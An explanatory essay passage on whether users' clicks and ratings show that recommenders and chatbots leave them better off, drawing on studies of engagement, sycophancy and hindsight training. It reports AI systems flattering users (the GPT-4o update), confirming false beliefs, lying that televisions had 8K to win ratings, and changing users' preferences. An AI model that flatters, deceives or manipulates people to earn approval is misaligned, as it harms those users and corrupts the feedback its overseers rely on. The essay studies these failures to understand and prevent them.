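Some evidence suggests that people eventually turn away from content that tempts them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the ranking terms for quality, including those that held back clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were slightly more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. A platform that ran the test for only a month would have wrongly concluded that removing the terms keeps users more active.

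### Asking users as well as watching them

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual items. Few users answer them, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. These predictions can be weak, and one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) also reports very low engagement with surveys, in this case weekly ones on a news service, although its researchers had tried to keep them short.

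Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen Facebook users how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 percent. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and reduced low ones by 6.84 percent. Total engagement also rose by 5.2 percent, so in this case Meta did not have to give up engagement to get better ratings. But a high rating doesn't show that watching the video was good for the user, since a video that matches her interests can still keep her up too late.

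*Retentive Relevance*, by another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day returns better than clicks and likes did, and better than answers about whether a video was worth their time. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.63, so they overlap but don't measure the same thing. The question about returning is useful to a company that wants people to come back, but it is less useful as a measure of welfare, because someone can correctly predict that she will return to something she considers a waste of time.

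*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines choices with ratings. In its model, each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value t. The user chooses items by the score c·u + (1 − c)·t and rates them by f·u + (1 − f)·t. The key assumption is that f is greater than c, because people think more carefully when rating something than when choosing it.

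Suppose a documentary has u = 8 and t = 2, a gossip video has u = 3 and t = 9, and a user has c = 0.3 and f = 0.8. When she chooses, the documentary scores 3.8 and the gossip video scores 7.2, so she watches the gossip video. But she would rate the documentary higher, at 6.8 compared with 4.2. Someone who knew both scores and both weights could solve for u and t, but Anwar and colleagues had to estimate all of these from data. Their method did better than recommenders that ignored temptation, in simulations and on a set of real film ratings.

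They also explain why a recommender shouldn't simply offer whatever is most enriching. One of them once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. A recommendation helps only if the person takes it up, so the best one may be a fairly good film that they will watch. If a student is avoiding her revision, it may be best to recommend nothing.

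Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to outings. Their recommender suggests an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip, or if the user is expected to lose little compared with her best alternative. They have tested it only on simulated travellers, whose true utilities they could look up. A system for real travellers would first have to estimate those utilities, which is the original problem.

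### Are preferences the wrong target?

These methods all try to work out what people really want, which some critics think is the wrong aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the view, which it named "preferentist", that an AI system should satisfy a person's preferences or, if it serves many people, their combined preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, goes further. It holds that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often make societies work badly. It would therefore put non-negotiable objective standards first, and accepts that these would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences.

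*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though they agree that preferences should not be circular. The paper treats such choices as a sign of limited comprehension, not something an AI system should copy. One remedy it discusses is to ask about only some pairs and infer the rest. If someone says she prefers A to B and B to C, the system infers that she prefers A to C. This guarantees consistency, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. If the system had asked the same person about B and C, then C and A, it would have inferred that she prefers B to A.

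The best reply to these critics is that using choices as evidence requires fewer assumptions about what is good for people than using any other evidence available. The usual case for consumer sovereignty applies to developers too, since they know very little about the lives of their millions of users. Even *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which favours correcting for bias, warns of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite people's explicit feedback. The objective standards in *Position* are open to the same objection, since someone has to choose them.

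Choices are useful evidence of what benefits people, but not every choice should be taken at face value. A developer who treats each click as a sign of benefit assumes that people don't click on things they would rather avoid. It is less presumptuous to let users correct the system's conclusions, for example with a button that lets them request fewer videos of a certain kind and overrides what their clicks suggest. Cunningham and colleagues report that requests made with such controls agree well with surveys and measures of quality. But few people use the controls, so developers still have to decide what to infer about everyone else.

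## Do people's ratings of AI show whether it leaves them better off?

People rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, whereas they click on a link before seeing what is behind it. Ratings therefore seem to give developers a closer measure of experienced utility than clicks do. How close depends on when the user gives the rating and what she knows by then.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to answer a hurtful message from her sister. The chatbot drafts an angry reply, she sends it, and the sisters stop speaking. The developer could collect evidence from her at four points.

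| Signal | What she knows | What it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| She clicks on the chatbot's offer to draft a reply | Only what the offer promises | Decision utility |
| She gives the draft a thumbs-up | What the draft says | Instant utility, mixed with predicted utility |
| She rates the session when it ends | How the whole conversation went | Remembered utility, mixed with predicted utility |
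| She rates it again three weeks later | How her sister reacted | Remembered utility, informed by the consequences |

The thumbs-up and the end-of-session rating are immediate, and the one she gives three weeks later is a hindsight rating. An immediate rating of advice is partly a forecast, because she can tell at once whether the draft expresses her anger but has to guess how her sister will take it. The end-of-session rating also relies on memory, so one striking answer or a warm goodbye may count for more than the rest of the conversation.

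None of these signals measures the total utility of using the chatbot, which includes how she felt on every day of the quarrel. To find out whether the chatbot left her better off, someone would also have to compare those days with the days she would have had without it.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

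OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs ratings score them 4 and 9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If its weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before.

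Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The results suggested that the users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI then had no specific test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

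This is weak evidence about the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things together and called its explanation an early assessment. The failure of the user test is more informative. The test was designed to find out whether people liked the model, and its results were favourable, but OpenAI rejected that version three days after releasing it. OpenAI did not report whether the users who had liked the update later changed their minds, or whether it had harmed them. It overruled their ratings on its own judgment, and has since said that it will block a release over such behaviour even when user tests look good.

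### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see how ratings change as people get used to a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults to match the population in age, gender and race, and had them talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

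The chatbots differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. To control this precisely, Kirk and colleagues found a direction v in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that made it behave in this way. While the model was writing, they replaced its activity a at one layer with

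a + λ·v,

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the chatbot seek a relationship and negative ones made it cold and formal. With an ordinary written instruction, users could have talked the chatbot out of its assigned manner, but they could not easily undo this change. Chance decided which version each person got, and also whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics.

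After every conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. The table gives the average differences between the two kinds of chatbot. The top five rows cover the whole month, and the others come from the end of it.

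| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
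| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

People's sadness at the end of each week grew over the month, while their sense that the chatbot understood them declined. Both changes were faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. In a human friendship, attachment may deepen as the novelty wears off because the friends come to know each other better, but here people grew more attached while feeling less understood.

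Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting and liking moving in different directions. They sorted participants by whether their sadness (wanting) and their ratings of the chatbot (liking) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45 percent and both fell for 18 percent. For 14 percent, liking rose while wanting fell. The remaining 23 percent wanted the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues consider a possible sign of dependency.

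That 23 percent includes users of every version, even the coldest, so the effect of friendliness has to be measured by comparing groups. The worrying pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one. It was about 9 points more common among people who discussed their feelings with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

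Sadness is a doubtful measure of wanting. A student may be sad that a good evening class has ended without feeling any pull to go back. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. In their one test of behaviour, Kirk and colleagues let people choose at the end between leaving at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44 percent stayed, but people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were not clearly more likely to stay than people who had used the cold ones.

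The finding on health is firmer, because it comes from established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional health, and the plausible range for the effect was narrow, at 0.05 standard deviations either way. Kirk and colleagues also compared their participants with 1,506 others who had used the chatbot only once. Emotional health was no better after a month of emotional conversations than after a single session, although people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

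These results may not extend to people who seek out an AI companion. Participants received £12 an hour and could not choose their chatbot or whether to talk about politics or their feelings. Because they were paid to come back, we don't know how many would have returned without pay. The chatbot was also much smaller than the leading models of the time, and the study lasted a month, while some people use AI companions for much longer. Lonely or mentally ill users might respond differently from the general population.

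For a developer, the trial mainly shows how much early ratings can overstate an advantage. After one session, the friendlier versions' lead in engagement was almost three times as large as it was at the end of the month. People still found those versions more engaging after a month, though. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but nobody has tested that. The wording of the question mattered even more than its timing, since a developer who asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have seen no advantage for friendliness on any day of the month.

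### Approving of advice that misleads

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use by analyzing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used Claude models to rate the conversations so that no researcher had to see private conversations. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

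They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that his colleagues are spying on him, tell a woman that her partner is a narcissist and that she must leave, or write every word of a man's messages to someone he is dating. Such a conversation could cause harm, but it isn't proof that any occurred. The partner may really be cruel, and the man may have wanted to say exactly what the chatbot wrote.

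Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder cases were more frequent, and moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the share overall.

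| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had accepted value judgments that were not their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

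People in the last group had often sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes.

The low ratings are less informative than they seem. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give poor ratings. Someone who acted badly on the chatbot's advice without regretting it would probably not have appeared in this group. The high ratings are more useful evidence, because a belief counts as false whether or not the user is pleased with it.

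The comparison also doesn't establish that people approved because of the misleading answers. People who come for reassurance may rate generously, and nobody asked them to rate a more sceptical answer to the same question. They rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have been for something else the chatbot said. The data include only people who chose to leave a rating.

A further experiment suggests that training need not pass this bias on in full. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 answers to each with a Claude model. They then used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from groups of increasing size. If the reward model had favoured answers that took over the user's judgment, they would have become more common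 among its picks as the groups grew, but their frequency changed little. So the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did not counteract it either.

### What hindsight cannot see

Waiting to collect ratings doesn't fully solve these problems, because a hindsight rating reflects a harm only if the user finds out that something went wrong, connects it with the chatbot and tells the developer.

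The woman who sent the angry reply will probably do the first two, because her sister's silence is hard to miss. The man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him may never realize he is wrong. If they stop talking when he enters the room, he will take it as confirmation, and his opinion of the chatbot may keep rising. People who do see their mistake may stop using the chatbot, in which case its records won't show their regret.

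Even a well-informed user cannot notice some losses. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. No participant could have noticed this difference, because each was assigned only one topic. The researchers could detect it only by comparing the randomly assigned groups.

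People also come to terms with what they have done. A woman who left her partner on a chatbot's advice has a motive to remember the relationship as worse than it was. If she gives the advice five stars a year later, the advice may have been good, or she may just have come to accept her decision. Hindsight can also be too harsh. A patient who chooses an operation with a 95 percent success rate may blame whoever recommended it if it fails, even though the recommendation was sound.

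### Training on hindsight

Despite these gaps, a rating made in hindsight should be better than an immediate one when the consequences are plain. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which trains chatbots on hindsight ratings without waiting for real consequences or exposing anyone to them.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three on offer. Her utility is −1 if she buys one that lacks 8K and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys one that has it, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price she paid, so it is 1 if she bought the cheapest suitable one and 0.5 if she paid twice as much as necessary.

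When she rates the conversation, she doesn't yet know what the television is like, so she relies on what she believes. In simplified form, her rating reflects

expected utility = Σ b(s)·U(s),

where s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K, U(s) is her utility in that state, and b(s) is how likely she thinks it is after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot can raise this sum by changing b instead of by helping her.

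Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K and she is left 90 percent sure that this is true, her expected utility from buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She buys it and gives the chatbot a good rating, but her actual utility is −1. Training the chatbot on her immediate ratings therefore rewards it for lying.

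Hindsight training changes what the evaluator knows when giving feedback. It has five steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A separate AI model, called a world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
4. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares it with another conversation and picks the better one.
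5. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons by the usual methods.

The probability p(s) that the world model assigns to each state now replaces the belief b(s). The world model doesn't need access to what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by persuading her of something false. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. If it wrongly outputs 8K in 20 percent of cases, the average reward for lying is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is still worse than 0. But if it were wrong in 60 percent of cases, the average reward would be +0.2, and the chatbot would learn to sell televisions that customers don't want.

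During training, another AI model played both the customer and the evaluator. Under standard training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K when none did, whereas its counterpart with hindsight training told the truth. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

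They then tested two of the shopping assistants on 200 people, with half using each. Participants rated the conversation from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the conversation again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
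|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants about equally good, with the worse one very slightly ahead. For the hindsight-trained assistant, people's immediate ratings correlated with how well they had done, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other one.

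The experiment is convincing about shopping but doesn't settle harder cases. The researchers told people what to look for and prepared the chatbots' replies in advance, and no one had to live with a disappointing television. Most importantly, a single fact that anyone could check, whether the television had 8K resolution, determined whether the purchase had been a mistake. To simulate the consequences of leaving a partner, a world model would have to predict years of two people's lives, and the evaluator would then have to decide whether those years were good ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with long-term effects will need other forms of simulation.

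One possible advantage of simulated hindsight over real hindsight is that the evaluator learns the outcome even when the user never would. The method could therefore penalize a chatbot for confirming a false belief that its user still holds. This would work for a belief about vaccines, because the world model can draw on medical knowledge. It would not help much with the man who suspects his colleagues, because the world model has no more information than the chatbot about what they are doing.

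### Who judges instead?

Every alternative to the immediate rating has someone other than the user in the moment decide what counts as a benefit. With hindsight ratings, the same user decides later. By then she has usually learned something, but she may also have forgotten things or become attached to the chatbot.

In a trial with questionnaires, such as the one on relationship-seeking chatbots, researchers judge whether AI leaves people better off by comparing groups. This can reveal effects that no individual could notice, but the result may depend on what the researchers choose to ask. In that trial, the friendlier chatbots did better on immediate mood, the same on emotional health and worse on signs of attachment, so someone still has to decide which of these matters most. An average can also hide harm to some groups of users.

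A developer can instead write down what it thinks a good assistant would do and train the model to do it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision based on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, a chatbot that writes all of a man's romantic messages could fail him even if he gives every one a thumbs-up.

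Anthropic trains Claude on a comparable document, called a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to encourage people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. This is also a hindsight standard, but Claude has to predict what people would later endorse.

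Written principles can cover harms that ratings miss, and outsiders can read them and object. But they help only if the company applies them well. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to train models for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment is welcome, but someone at OpenAI has to decide which time on the site is beneficial, and the company earns money from people who stay. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the revised document much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. For user benefit, the difficult cases are those in which people want something that may be bad for them.

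It is also too early to say whether the revision has helped anyone. OpenAI said at the time that its models did not yet fully reflect the new document, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

### Is it paternalistic to discount a thumbs-up?

An adult who asks for a warm and flattering chatbot knows what he is asking for. A developer that gives him a cooler one for his own good overrides his wishes, much like an official who decides what people should eat. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for directive answers may reflect a lasting human desire to defer, which isn't always bad. They also warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own, "however well-intentioned", takes something from the user.

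The objection has little force against hindsight training for the shopping assistant. The customer wanted an 8K television all along, and the better chatbot told her the truth and let her decide. Nobody overruled her wishes, except perhaps a wish to hear good news. Her case resembles that of the man with the faulty toaster, who would have chosen differently if he had known the facts.

It is a stronger argument against making chatbots less friendly. After a month, people still found the friendlier versions more engaging, and using them had not made their health worse. A developer who removed the friendliness on this evidence would take away a small pleasure to prevent an attachment that has not been shown to hurt most people. The balance could be different for users at risk of dependency, but the trial did not study them separately.

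Developers can avoid some of this by letting users decide. Several already let people choose between a warm and a businesslike manner, and a user could also tell the chatbot in advance to challenge her when she is angry. But such settings bring back the problem of the woman who plans a task on Monday and skips it on Tuesday. If a user asks for honest criticism in the morning and tells the chatbot to stop criticizing her at night, the developer must decide which instruction it follows. Relying on the thumbs-up is not neutral either, because it favours the judgment she makes in the first few seconds.

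### When the AI changes what people want

All of these remedies become less reliable if using an AI system changes the preferences people later use to judge it. Suppose a woman values an evening with friends at 5 and an evening with a chatbot at 2. After six months of nightly conversations with the chatbot, she values an evening with friends at 3 and one with the chatbot at 6. Each evening she now spends with the chatbot instead of friends is a loss of 3 by her original preferences but a gain of 3 by her new ones. In hindsight, she will sincerely give the chatbot an excellent rating.

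In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues analyzed this problem mathematically. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. If her preferences can change, a system trained to earn high ratings can earn them by changing her preferences as well as by serving her, and the training will reward both, even if no one intends it to. A developer who rewarded only the woman's later satisfaction would be rewarding whatever produced it, including the change in her.

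The obvious solutions all have drawbacks. If the developer judged everything by the user's original preferences, a chatbot that taught her to love opera would get no credit, because she didn't care for opera when she started. Judging by her later preferences would reward manipulation. The developer could count only changes that are improvements by both standards, but this would leave most of the interesting cases undecided, as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does when people's choices conflict. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and found that each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be much use.

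Hindsight training has the same problem. It protects people from false beliefs about what they will get, but Liang and colleagues' definition of utility assumes that what people want stays the same. The customer in their example needs 8K resolution before, during and after the conversation. If a chatbot talked her out of caring about resolution, it could sell her an ordinary television, and she would be content with it in hindsight. Waiting longer before asking people for a rating can make the problem worse, because it gives the chatbot more time to change what they want.

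Some evidence suggests that such changes happen. In the month-long trial, people who had used relationship-seeking chatbots became more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had used cold ones, after adjusting for how inclined they had been at the start. They also thought of the chatbot less as a tool and more as a friend, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. A single session had no clear effect on interest in companionship a month later. But greater interest doesn't necessarily mean that people's preferences changed. Some may have found talking to an AI more pleasant than they had expected, in which case they had only corrected a bad forecast.

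A trial could separate these explanations by asking people beforehand what they expected to enjoy and what kind of person they hoped to become. If the woman with the chatbot had said in January that she wanted to see more of her friends, but was spending her evenings at home in June, that would count against the chatbot, even if she was happy with those evenings. She might reply that she had been wrong about herself in January. The trial could show that the chatbot had changed her mind, but not whether the change was a mistake.
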